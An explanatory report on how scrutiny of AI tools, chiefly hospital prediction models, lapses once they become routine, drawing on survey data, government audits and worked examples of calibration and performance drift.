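# Loss of scrutiny after AI tools become routine, and re-assessment after deployment

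## What it means for an AI tool to become routine

Organisations usually test an artificial intelligence (AI) tool before they let staff rely on it. A hospital may try a prediction model on two wards before offering it to the rest, and a software company may give a coding assistant to one team first. If the results are good enough, the organisation approves the tool, and staff eventually stop thinking of it as new. Much of the testing often stops at about the same time. But the patients, the surrounding software and the tool's users keep changing, so a tool that met the standard for approval one year may not meet it three years later. Without further checks, the organisation has no good way to find out.

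Acceptance is the decision, after testing, to allow a tool into operational use. Embedding is the process by which the tool becomes an ordinary part of work that people no longer treat as new or optional. Scrutiny is any activity that could show the tool to be unfit, from a nurse's second look at a single output to a formal audit. Monitoring is narrower and means repeated measurement of a tool in use. Re-assessment is a fresh decision on whether to keep using the tool, made after re-examining its assumptions, ownership and oversight as well as its performance. An organisation can monitor a tool for years without re-assessing it if nobody has to make a decision based on the measurements. The provider is the company that develops or sells the tool, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

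### A hospital alert, from pilot to daily use

In an invented example, a hospital buys software that warns ward nurses when a patient is likely to become ill enough to need urgent treatment. The software combines pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and similar data into a risk score and shows an alert when the score passes a fixed threshold.

For three months the alert runs on two wards as a pilot. A doctor, a senior nurse, a data analyst and an engineer from the provider meet every week. Nurses fill in a short form whenever an alert seems wrong. The analyst follows every patient on the two wards, including those who never triggered an alert, and records what happened to them. Scaled to 1,000 patients, the results are these:

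| | Deteriorated | Stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alert | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the alert fires, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of stable patients for whom it stays silent, here 810 of 900, or 90%. A nurse who hears an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends on how common deterioration is as well as on sensitivity and specificity. When 10% of patients deteriorate, it is (0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90), or about 47%. Slightly more than half of the alerts are therefore false, even though the alert stays silent for 90% of stable patients.

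The analyst also checks calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. Among patients with a score of 30%, about 30 in 100 should deteriorate. A model can rank patients correctly and still be badly calibrated. If only 15 in 100 of that group deteriorate, a threshold that staff believe marks a 30% risk actually marks a risk of about 15%.

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts* (2026) describes a pilot on three general wards of a university hospital, where AI alerts warned nurses of patients at risk of pressure ulcers. Fifty-five nurses completed a questionnaire, and the researchers kept field notes. Of 428 patients, 128 received at least one warning, and nurses followed 101 of those warnings with a care plan. Some nurses at first had trouble telling a prediction that an ulcer might form from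 the detection of one that had already formed.

At the invented hospital, a committee reads the pilot report, accepts the alert and extends it to every ward. When the project closes, the doctor returns to full-time clinical work, the analyst moves to another project, staff stop using the form, and a help desk replaces the provider's engineer. Some scrutiny remains. The IT department checks that the software is running, nurses still judge each alert at the bedside, and a serious injury to a patient would prompt an investigation. But nobody compares the alerts, or the cases where there was no alert, with what later happened to patients, so the table can no longer be filled in.

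### The work that makes a practice routine

Knowing how a practice becomes routine helps explain how scrutiny at the hospital could lapse without anyone deciding to end it. *Implementing, Embedding, and Integrating Practices* (May and Finch, 2009) sets out normalisation process theory, which distinguishes implementation, the organised work of introducing a practice, from embedding, which makes it a routine part of everyday life, and from integration, which sustains it there. The theory's central claim is that people produce routines through four kinds of work, and have to keep investing in that work for the practice to last.

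People first have to make sense of the practice, which May and Finch called coherence. On the ward, nurses need a shared idea of what an alert means and how it differs from the vital-sign chart they already use. They also have to commit to it, which the theory calls cognitive participation. Someone champions the alert, others agree to take part, and the group comes to see responding to it as a proper part of nursing. Collective action is the work of carrying out the practice, including who answers the alert, with what skills and in what time. Through appraisal, or reflexive monitoring, people judge whether the practice is worth having and sometimes change it as a result.

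May and Finch illustrated this with a service that replaced face-to-face diagnosis of skin disease with diagnosis from digital images. The clinicians had agreed on what remote diagnosis was, but when they used it they found that they lost knowledge of the patient that they used to gain in person. Nurses felt that the service enhanced their skills, but doctors' confidence in the images fell over time, and the service was never properly integrated with the clinic's other work. Researchers now apply the same four headings to AI. *Anticipated Barriers and Facilitators to the Implementation of an AI Tool* (2026) used them to sort staff expectations of a tool for improving hospital air quality. Staff already disagreed about the tool's value at the sense-making stage, with organisational staff optimistic and clinical and infection-control staff more sceptical.

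Appraisal is one of the four kinds of work, so scrutiny can continue after a practice becomes embedded. But May and Finch expected appraisal to change. They treated a shift from explicit to tacit appraisal as an important sign that a practice has become embedded, and they observed that informal evaluation, which clinicians describe as experience, seems more compatible with embedding than formal trials are.

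That shift matters a good deal for the alert, because bedside experience covers only part of the table. Nurses see the 90 false alerts because each one sends them to a stable patient. The 20 missed patients are among 830 who triggered no alert, and on the ward they look like any other patients who became ill, so someone has to go back and count them. A ward that relies on tacit appraisal could therefore judge fairly well how often the alert is wrong when it fires, but have almost no idea of its sensitivity.

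May and Finch acknowledged limits to their theory. They did not claim it could always predict which practices would become embedded. It also explains only how practices become routine, not whether they do any good. For example, a useless alert could become embedded if people found it meaningful and easy to fit into their work.

### When a tool sinks into the background

*Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) describes what an embedded tool is like for the people around it. The paper studied software meant to link some 1,400 biologists who worked on the same species of worm, and argued that infrastructure is a relation between a technology and somebody's work. A household's water supply is in the background for a cook, but it is what a plumber works on, so the useful question is when something is infrastructure, and for whom. Two of the eight properties the paper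 lists are that infrastructure supports tasks without having to be set up again for each one, and that newcomers learn to take it for granted as they join the group.

During the pilot, the nurse used the alert and the analyst examined it. Once the analyst left, the alert was still in use but nobody was examining it. A nurse who joins in the third year learns about the alert and the location of the emergency trolley in the same week, and has probably never heard of the pilot.

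Star and Ruhleder also observed that infrastructure is normally invisible but becomes visible when it breaks down, as when a server fails, a bridge washes out, or the power goes off. A failure should therefore bring back people's attention, but only if they can notice it, and a broken alert that no longer fires looks the same as a working alert with no problem to detect.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a computerised reminder, much simpler than AI, that prompted doctors to check thyroid function in patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. According to ThinkReliability, the reminder malfunctioned from 2009 until February 2013. A researcher noticed the problem by chance while demonstrating the system, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. The researcher's team then found three more malfunctions. Wright, Hickman and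 colleagues (2016) concluded in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that such faults often persist for long periods and that alerts which fail to fire are particularly hard to detect.

### Why organisations want routine use

It would be a mistake to read any of this as a case against embedding. A hospital buys an alert so that it will work at three in the morning on a short-staffed ward, when nobody from the project team is about. McLoughlin (2026), in *Living Above The Algorithm*, a review of research on how AI becomes normal, makes the point that normalisation is not in itself undesirable. The danger McLoughlin identifies is that people mistake what is normal for what is legitimate. (Normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because no disaster follows, is a separate idea with a confusingly similar name.)

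Some of the benefits may be large. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports on 11 American hospitals where a deterioration model alerted rapid response teams. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Changes in staffing or in the mix of patients can also cause such a fall, so randomised trials provide stronger evidence. In one such trial, CONCERN, two health systems tested a warning system based on nurses' observations. AMIA, the American informatics association, reports a 35.6% lower risk of death.

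The wider trial evidence is much less clear. In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled randomised trials of surveillance on ordinary wards and in similar settings. For alerts based on predictive models, they estimated the odds of death at 1.22 times those under standard care, with a 95% credible interval from 0.61 to 2.31. That range includes both substantial benefit and substantial harm, and they rated their confidence in the estimate as very low. Their main analysis did not include CONCERN, which covered intensive care as well as other wards.

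Yin and colleagues explain the uncertainty by pointing out that a model can accurately identify high-risk patients and still change nothing if nobody is clearly responsible for acting, or if the warning arrives after staff have already recognised the problem. The benefit may depend on the whole chain from data to response, and a dependable response comes largely from routine. So when the invented hospital accepted its alert, its staff knew from the 80% and 90% figures that the alert was fairly accurate, but they did not yet know whether it would save anyone.

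### How quickly tools become ordinary

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers from 2,203 American hospitals. In 2025, 81% of hospitals used AI of some kind. Hospitals using predictive AI, which includes the invented alert, made up 69%, and 70% reported predicting the risks or health trajectories of inpatients. Generative AI, which produces new text or other content, had reached 77% of hospitals, mostly because of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note.

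Use of generative AI in US hospitals grew fast, though a little less fast than the headline figures suggest. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) put use in 2024 at 31.5%, counting only AI built into the electronic health record. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, so use almost doubled in a year. The 77% figure also includes AI outside the record. Richwine and colleagues note that this growth was faster than the spread of electronic records between 2011 and 2014, which large federal incentives supported.

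A "yes" on such a survey doesn't show that a hospital has embedded AI in its routine work. One knowledgeable person answered for each hospital, and the answer could describe a trial in a single clinic or a tool used on every ward. Two other findings suggest how a tool might become routine without much notice. Hospitals with any AI in use reported about nine applications each, out of 16 on the list, so it seems unlikely that every one gets a weekly meeting. And 74% of the hospitals with predictive AI had models from the company that supplied their health record system. A tool built into software the staff already use may never have had its own project.

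### Never evaluated, lapsed or changed

Suppose the invented alert has run for four years, and a new medical director asks what evidence supports it. The staff answer that the hospital has always used it. Three different histories could lead to that answer, and people often fail to distinguish them when they complain that nobody checks these tools any more.

The hospital may never have evaluated the alert properly. Perhaps it relied on the provider's figures from other hospitals, or switched the alert on during a software update. This is realistic, since Everson and colleagues report that about a third of the hospitals using predictive models in 2024 had not checked most of them for accuracy on their own patients. In that case scrutiny has not lapsed, because the hospital never applied it. The hospital needs a first evaluation and will have no earlier result to compare it with.

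The evaluation may instead have been sound and then lapsed, as in the story above. The hospital has a baseline, so an analyst could repeat the pilot's measurements and compare the results with the original 80% and 90%. Until someone does, staff may keep quoting the old figures as though they described the alert's current performance.

The remaining possibility is that scrutiny changed form. The weekly meeting may have given way to an automatic quarterly report that compares alerts with outcomes on every ward, which would be better scrutiny than the pilot had. It may also have given way to checks that measure something else. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses six categories of audit after deployment: whether the tool still performs as intended, whether the systems around it run reliably, how people interact with it, whether it is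 safe and secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has. A hospital could check every day that the alert software is running, and every year that its paperwork is in order, and still not know how many deteriorating patients the software misses. The medical director therefore has to ask what each remaining check could detect, because neither the number of checks nor the end of the meetings reliably shows whether scrutiny has declined.

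## How much evaluation continues after an AI tool goes live

Many real hospitals are in a similar position to the invented one. In 2024, between 42% and 47% of the American hospitals that used predictive models did not report monitoring most of them after launch, according to two analyses of the same survey. Figures like these are evidence of a gap, meaning that organisations scrutinise their tools too little to know whether they work. There is much less evidence of a decline, meaning that the same tools used to get more scrutiny than they get now.

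### What American hospitals report

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals every year about information technology, and in 2023 it began asking about machine learning and other predictive models. The hospital's chief information officer usually fills in the survey. In 2024 the association asked hospitals what proportion of their predictive AI models their staff had evaluated on local data for accuracy, for bias (whether a model works less well for some groups of patients), and through monitoring after implementation.

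*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) combined the 2023 and 2024 answers from 2,562 hospitals. Everson and colleagues analysed the 2024 answers separately. The percentages below are shares of the hospitals that use predictive models, and a hospital generally counts as having evaluated its models only if it evaluated most or all of them.

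| | 2023, Huang and colleagues | 2024, Huang and colleagues | 2024, Everson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% | 52.9% |
| Monitoring after implementation | not given | 58.1% | 53.3% |

The two analyses differ by four or five points for the same year, presumably because they included different hospitals and treated missing answers differently. Everson and colleagues also counted how many of the three kinds of evaluation each hospital did. They found that 46.7% did all three for most of their models, 32.6% did none, and only about a fifth fell in between. This suggests that evaluation depends largely on whether a hospital has staff assigned to do it, and less on the particular tool.

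Hospitals with fewer resources evaluate their AI tools less. In *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of the 2023 answers that found evaluation was less common at rural hospitals, hospitals serving deprived areas and critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural hospitals that receive special federal payments). Everson and colleagues note that independent hospitals also evaluated less than members of larger groups. Bielick and colleagues attribute this to the money, expertise and patient numbers that local evaluation requires, and point out that the hospitals least able to evaluate a tool often serve the patients it is most likely to harm.

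Even a hospital willing to evaluate its tool may have too few patients to measure its performance precisely. Suppose a small hospital runs the invented alert, and it catches 16 of the 20 deteriorating patients seen during the evaluation. The measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. With the pilot's 100 deteriorating patients, the same sensitivity would have an interval of about 71% to 87%. The small hospital could evaluate the alert properly and still not know whether it was good or mediocre. Bielick and colleagues suggest that similar hospitals pool their data in such cases.

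### How far to trust the answers

A hospital that tested a model once, before launch, could truthfully report that it had evaluated the model's accuracy. Only the monitoring question is clearly about what happens after launch, and a hospital that compares alerts with outcomes every month could give the same answer as one that checked once, six weeks after launch. The threshold of "most" is also based on the number of models, not their importance. A hospital could meet it by monitoring six models that predict missed appointments while ignoring the one that warns of deteriorating patients.

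Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Respondents who don't know who developed a model may also be unable to say reliably whether anyone monitors it.

In 2024, 2,253 of 4,376 hospitals (51.5%) responded. Huang and colleagues found that hospitals that did not respond tended to be smaller, more rural and less often part of a larger group. Both teams gave more weight to respondents of the kinds that replied less often, which corrects for size and location but not for anything the researchers could not measure. If hospitals with no evaluation programme were also less likely to respond, the true rates are lower than the published ones.

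These errors don't all bias the results in the same direction. Most hospitals use models from the company that supplies their health record system, and that company might track a model's accuracy across its customers without every hospital's information officer knowing, so some monitoring probably goes unreported. But hospital staff have little reason to make their own evaluation look worse than it is. Since about a third of the hospitals using these models reported none of the three kinds of evaluation for most of their models, it seems fairly safe to conclude that a gap exists.

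The questions about evaluation covered only predictive models, although hospitals were also adopting generative AI. Everson and colleagues found that hospitals that monitored most of their predictive models were about as likely as other hospitals to already use generative AI built into the health record (40.4% against 39.4%), but much more likely to plan to adopt it within a year (39.4% against 17.5%).

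### What published research describes

Journal articles should give more detail than a questionnaire, but there are few of them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies of what happens to clinical AI after development. The search had no start date and ran up to 28 February 2026, and the review included 18 studies. Only some followed a tool in live use. Others ran a model on current patients without letting it guide their care, developed monitoring methods, tested how well a model would perform under new conditions, or examined governance and staff readiness.

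El Arab and colleagues described the direct evidence from live use as limited, mostly from high-income countries and weighted towards radiology. They also found that organisations could act on monitoring more easily when they had connected it to a way of correcting the tool. But they did not systematically search regulators' databases, providers' documents or hospitals' own reports. If the analyst at the invented hospital had sent a quarterly report to a committee, the review would not have included it. The small number of studies therefore reflects how little researchers have published about monitoring, and is a poor guide to how much hospitals do.

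In November 2026, Yesil's *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* said that a review of 12 studies had found none that reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after deployment, even though nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. If true, this would be the closest the literature comes to showing that scrutiny declines. Yesil names neither the review nor its authors, so readers cannot check how the 12 studies were chosen or what counted as a formal mechanism.

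Yesil also concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", but the evidence shows only that no study reported it. Researchers often write about a tool soon after its launch, before there are later years of use to describe. The sample of 12 is also small. If 22% of all deployments had formal clinician oversight, a random sample of 12 would still contain none of them about one time in 20. The finding is worth following up, but it is too weak to support the headline.

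Staff at George Eliot Hospital NHS Trust in England assessed their own AI tools retrospectively in *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues, 2026). They drew up a 46-item checklist from the trust's experience, mainly with a tool that detects fractures and another that supports prostate scanning. They then scored what the trust had in place when each tool went live or began its pilot, giving one point for an item that was present and half a point for one partly present. Both tools got full marks for information governance and ethics. The fracture tool scored 2 out of 5 and the prostate tool 1 out of 5 on monitoring, evaluation and stop rules (criteria for suspending a tool). These were each tool's lowest scores across the checklist's eight areas.

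The scores warrant some caution because people familiar with the projects assigned them, using a checklist they had built from the same projects. The prostate tool was also still at an early stage. The gap in monitoring already existed on the first day, and the trust then developed monitoring in response to problems. For the fracture tool, at least, scrutiny of this kind seems to have grown after launch.

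### The Pentagon audit

Government audits usefully supplement surveys because auditors can ask for records and question the officials responsible. On 14 October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of responsible AI at the Department of Defense. Defence officials told GAO that the department had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, and asked each about a single use, such as automatic target recognition.

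EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that seven of the ten respondents said their system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.

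The auditors asked whether monitoring would take place, so the seven positive answers show what respondents expected, not how much monitoring has followed. The three respondents who did not know are in some ways more informative, because they were answering for a system that their own organisation had selected. But ten uses are less than 3% of the 378, and GAO cautioned that the results cannot show how common such answers would be elsewhere in the department. The survey also ended in August 2025, more than a year before publication.

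GAO's review contains one clear case of department-level scrutiny lapsing. Since May 2021 the Pentagon had run a Responsible AI Working Council, where staff from different parts of the department could work through problems together. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period. The council has since resumed, but without a charter that sets how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

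Unlike most of the other evidence, this case allows a comparison over time. But the council's job was to coordinate, so the checks on any particular system may not have changed without it. The staffing figures are harder to interpret. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The division with those posts has assessment, testing and monitoring among its tasks, so the vacancies matter. But without staffing figures for 2024, we can't tell whether the division has shrunk or was never fully staffed.

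### The tax agency audits

Several audits in 2026 examined AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. In one of them, the agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, reviewed five AI uses and found testing documentation for only one, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026).

IRS managers said that staff had completed the data checks for those four tools, and the inspectors did not find that the tools were untested. The managers acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk. The inspectors wrote that the managers had not made it a priority to document or standardise the procedures for such checks. The checks covered the quality of data before its use in a model, so the finding concerns the evidence at acceptance more than later events. It still matters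 for later scrutiny, because an official who wants to know in 2029 whether one of those tools has become worse will have no record to compare it with.

The IRS told the inspectors that it would complete impact assessments by November 2026 for high-impact AI already in use. "High-impact" is the government's term for uses that can significantly affect people's rights or safety. Some of these tools had evidently gone live before anyone finished assessing them, so the gap in assessment existed from the start. In *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, Cohn (2026) likewise reports that the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some uses.

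The agency's chatbots are a better test of continuing scrutiny because taxpayers were already using them. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the IRS collects data on their performance, but that the inspector general judged the data too unreliable to establish whether the chatbots work well. An official could have looked at the figures every month without learning whether taxpayers were getting correct answers. The IRS's written policy of measuring the continuing performance of its high-impact AI is of little help when the measurements are unreliable. *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026) reports a recommendation that the agency develop a process for gauging the accuracy of the chat applications in its automated collection service.

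A separate audit from March, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025. GAO also found that this inventory was incomplete and that staff cuts had left the agency with too few skilled employees to support or develop AI tools. Losing skilled staff could plausibly reduce scrutiny, but showing that it did would require comparing the checks on the same tools before and after the cuts.

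### Why rising rates do not rule out a decline

Most of this evidence was collected at a single point in time, so it cannot distinguish tools that are no longer scrutinized from tools that never were. The hospital survey is the main exception. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals evaluating accuracy rose by 8 percentage points and the share evaluating bias rose by 12. These increases may well reflect a real improvement in scrutiny.

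Part of the rise could come from a change in which hospitals answered. Huang and colleagues had 4,055 yearly responses from 2,562 hospitals, so 1,493 hospitals answered in both years and 1,069 in only one. A change in the ages of the tools could also contribute. As an invented example, suppose that hospital staff check 90% of tools in their first year of use, 60% in their second and 30% in their third, and then replace them. If these hospitals bought many more tools in 2024 than before, the overall share checked would rise that year, even though staff still checked a smaller share of older tools than of new ones.

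| Tool's year of use | Share checked | Tools in 2023 | Tools in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 100 | 300 |
| Second | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| Third | 30% | 100 | 100 |
| Overall share checked | | 60% | 72% |

The overall rate rises from 60% to 72% because new tools, which get the most scrutiny, make up more of the total. Scrutiny still falls steeply as each tool ages. If purchases slowed, the overall rate would drop even though hospitals treated each tool as before.

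Something like this could have affected the real survey. Huang and colleagues found that between 2023 and 2024, the use of predictive models rose by 19.9 percentage points for billing and 14.3 points for scheduling, so many hospitals had new tools that year. There is no evidence that this explains the rise in evaluation, but it means the survey can't show whether individual tools lose scrutiny over time, whichever way the yearly totals move.

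### A study that could show a decline

Researchers would need to follow the same tools for perhaps three or four years after acceptance and record the scrutiny each received. Meeting minutes, database queries and audit files would be better sources than people's memories. For the hypothetical alert, researchers would record how many patients were followed up each quarter, whether those included patients with no alert, who received the results, and whether a decision followed. This would also show whether scrutiny had ended or only changed form.

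A fairer measure of scrutiny than the number of checks is how large a fall in performance the remaining checks could detect, because a hospital can reasonably check less often once it has good evidence that a tool works. Suppose the alert's sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%. Using a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, a review of 100 deteriorating patients would almost always detect the drop, while a review of 20 would miss it about four times in ten. A hospital that moved from the larger review to the smaller one would have meaningfully reduced its scrutiny, even if the committee still met every quarter.

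The study should also include tools that went live in different years, so that researchers can compare one-year-old and three-year-old tools in the same calendar year. If every tool had launched together, they could not separate the effect of age from that of a new regulation or budget cut that changed scrutiny everywhere at once. They would also need to keep withdrawn tools in the analysis, because hospitals may withdraw a tool after good monitoring exposes a fault. Dropping such tools would leave the poorly monitored ones behind and create a false impression that scrutiny declines.

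Staff who know that researchers are counting their checks may carry out more of them. Researchers could avoid this by starting with tools that hospitals accepted several years ago and reconstructing the tools' history from existing records. A cheaper option would be for the American Hospital Association to ask hospitals when each major model went live and when staff last compared its predictions with patient outcomes, then link each hospital's answers from year to year. The invented hospital would report the same comparison date every year, from the last week of its pilot.

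## Why the evidence gathered at acceptance goes out of date

The hypothetical hospital's pilot tested one version of the software on the patients then on two wards, under the treatments staff gave at the time. The software, the patients and the treatments can all change. Performance drift, a change in a tool's accuracy after deployment, has three main causes. The conditions around the tool may change, the tool or the data it receives may change, or staff may act on its output and so change the outcomes they later use to judge it.

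Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, and that a single successful test shows only how the model performed in one place at one time. That is a good reason to distrust an old pilot report, but not every tool gets worse. Some models have kept their accuracy for years, and others were less accurate from the start than their buyers believed.

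### How the patients can change

Statisticians use X for a model's inputs, such as pulse and blood pressure, and Y for the outcome, here whether a patient deteriorates. P(X) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs, and P(Y) is how common the outcome is. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, is the risk for a patient with particular inputs. A risk model estimates this probability using data from past patients. Researchers use the term dataset shift, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* does, when the people whose data produced a model differ from the people it now serves.

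The pandemic changed P(X), the distribution of the model's inputs, in many hospitals. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) compared patients' data with the training data of a model that predicts death. In 2021 the distributions of lactate and albumin, two blood measurements, differed significantly from those in the training data. In 2023 they no longer did, so a shift can reverse. A change in P(X) does not by itself make predicted risks wrong. If a hospital starts admitting older patients and the model already estimates risk correctly at every age, its estimates remain correct. Predictions are more likely to be wrong when the new patients are of a kind that was rare in the training data.

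P(Y), the frequency of the outcome, can differ a great deal even between hospitals that treat the same disease. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts a complication of Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that can damage the arteries of the heart. The complication occurred in 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city, Suzhou, and 9.7% in another, Fuzhou. Because of this difference, the predicted risks were wrong until the researchers adjusted them. The frequency can change just as much over time within a single hospital.

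*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives an example of a change in P(Y|X): a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination would greatly overestimate the risk of death once most people had been vaccinated. Two patients with identical scans, one from 2020 and one from 2022, could face quite different risks because of vaccination, which the model does not take into account.

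These changes tend to happen together. The outcome rate, P(Y), is the average of P(Y|X) over all patients, so it can't change unless the mix of patients or their individual risks change too. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from a widely used sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first case to 21% three weeks after it. Part of this rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct but still too many for staff to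 handle.

### The same alert with fewer deteriorating patients

Suppose the invented hospital opens several wards for planned surgery, and the share of its patients who deteriorate falls from 10% to 4%. Suppose also that the alert still fires for 80% of those who deteriorate and stays silent for 90% of those who don't. For every 1,000 patients, the results are now these:

| | Deteriorated | Stayed stable | Total |
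|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 32 | 96 | 128 |
| No alert | 8 | 864 | 872 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is (0.80 × 0.04) / (0.80 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.96), which is 0.032 / 0.128, or 25%, down from 47% during the pilot. A nurse now finds that three out of four alerts are false, compared with just over half during the pilot, although the software, its sensitivity and its specificity have not changed.

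The total number of alerts fell from 170 to 128 because correct alerts fell from 80 to 32. False alerts rose slightly, from 90 to 96, because more patients were stable and could set one off. A manager who watched only the total might think the tool had improved.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but in a real hospital they may change. For instance, surgical patients might deteriorate in ways the alert detects less well, which would lower the predictive value further.

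### Why ranking can hold while calibration fails

The usual summary of a model's accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if a fault halved every score, it would stay the same even though the predicted risks would be badly wrong.

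The fall in the deterioration rate from 10% to 4% has a similar effect on the invented alert. A score of 30% corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The overall odds of deterioration were 10 to 90 during the pilot and are now 4 to 96, which is 0.375 times as high. Multiplying 0.43 by 0.375 gives 0.16, which corresponds to a risk of about 14%. By the same arithmetic, a score of 60% now means a risk of 36%. The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so their ranking stays the same, but an alert threshold left at 30% now corresponds to less than half that risk.

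Van Calster and colleagues describe a case of this in heart surgery. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after an operation, and researchers compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. The predicted risk had grown from about 1.4 times the actual death rate to 2.7 times. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline. Patients were getting older, which raised the predictions, while surgery and aftercare were probably getting safer.

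In another example, researchers built several kinds of model to predict kidney injury, using patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk as the rate of injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

Calibration matters most when people act once a predicted risk reaches a fixed threshold. If doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the predicted risk of serious prostate cancer reaches 10%, a model that overestimates risk will lead to many men having biopsies they don't need, even if it ranks patients well. An organisation that tracks only the AUROC would miss this problem, because the AUROC measures only ranking.

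Ranking can also get worse, for instance when patients become more alike and so harder to tell apart. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models for heart and circulatory disease, in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the data used to build the models to 0.64 in new data. About a third of that fall seems to have occurred because the new patients were more similar to one another.

### When the inputs or the software change

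Sometimes the patients stay the same and the hospital starts recording them differently. Yang, Karstens and colleagues studied this in *AI Gone Astray* (2022), using replicas of two commercial sepsis tools. The companies had not published the tools, so the researchers built models from the same types of data. They trained the models on intensive care patients treated at a Boston hospital in 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients. The table gives the AUROC of the neural network versions.

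| Inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, with diagnosis codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Full set, without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Vital signs and age only | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

In October 2015 the hospital replaced its ICD-9 diagnosis codes with the newer ICD-10. The network had not been trained on the new codes, so it no longer recognized a diagnosis of diabetes. By 2017–2019 its ranking was barely better than chance. Someone who checked it in 2013 would have found almost no change and might have concluded that it was safe to leave alone.

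Yang and colleagues call the coding change a major cause of the decline, and the comparison supports this for the neural network. The change explains much less of the decline in their simpler logistic regression models, whose scores fell by almost the same amount with diagnosis codes (from 0.706 to 0.626) as without them (from 0.715 to 0.633). The researchers also found that staff were taking fewer laboratory samples in the first hours of intensive care, and the standard definition of sepsis depends partly on when staff take samples. The recorded onset of sepsis moved from about 9 hours after admission to 12, so the outcome the models had to predict was also changing. Nobody retrained the models during the test, though a hospital might have done so.

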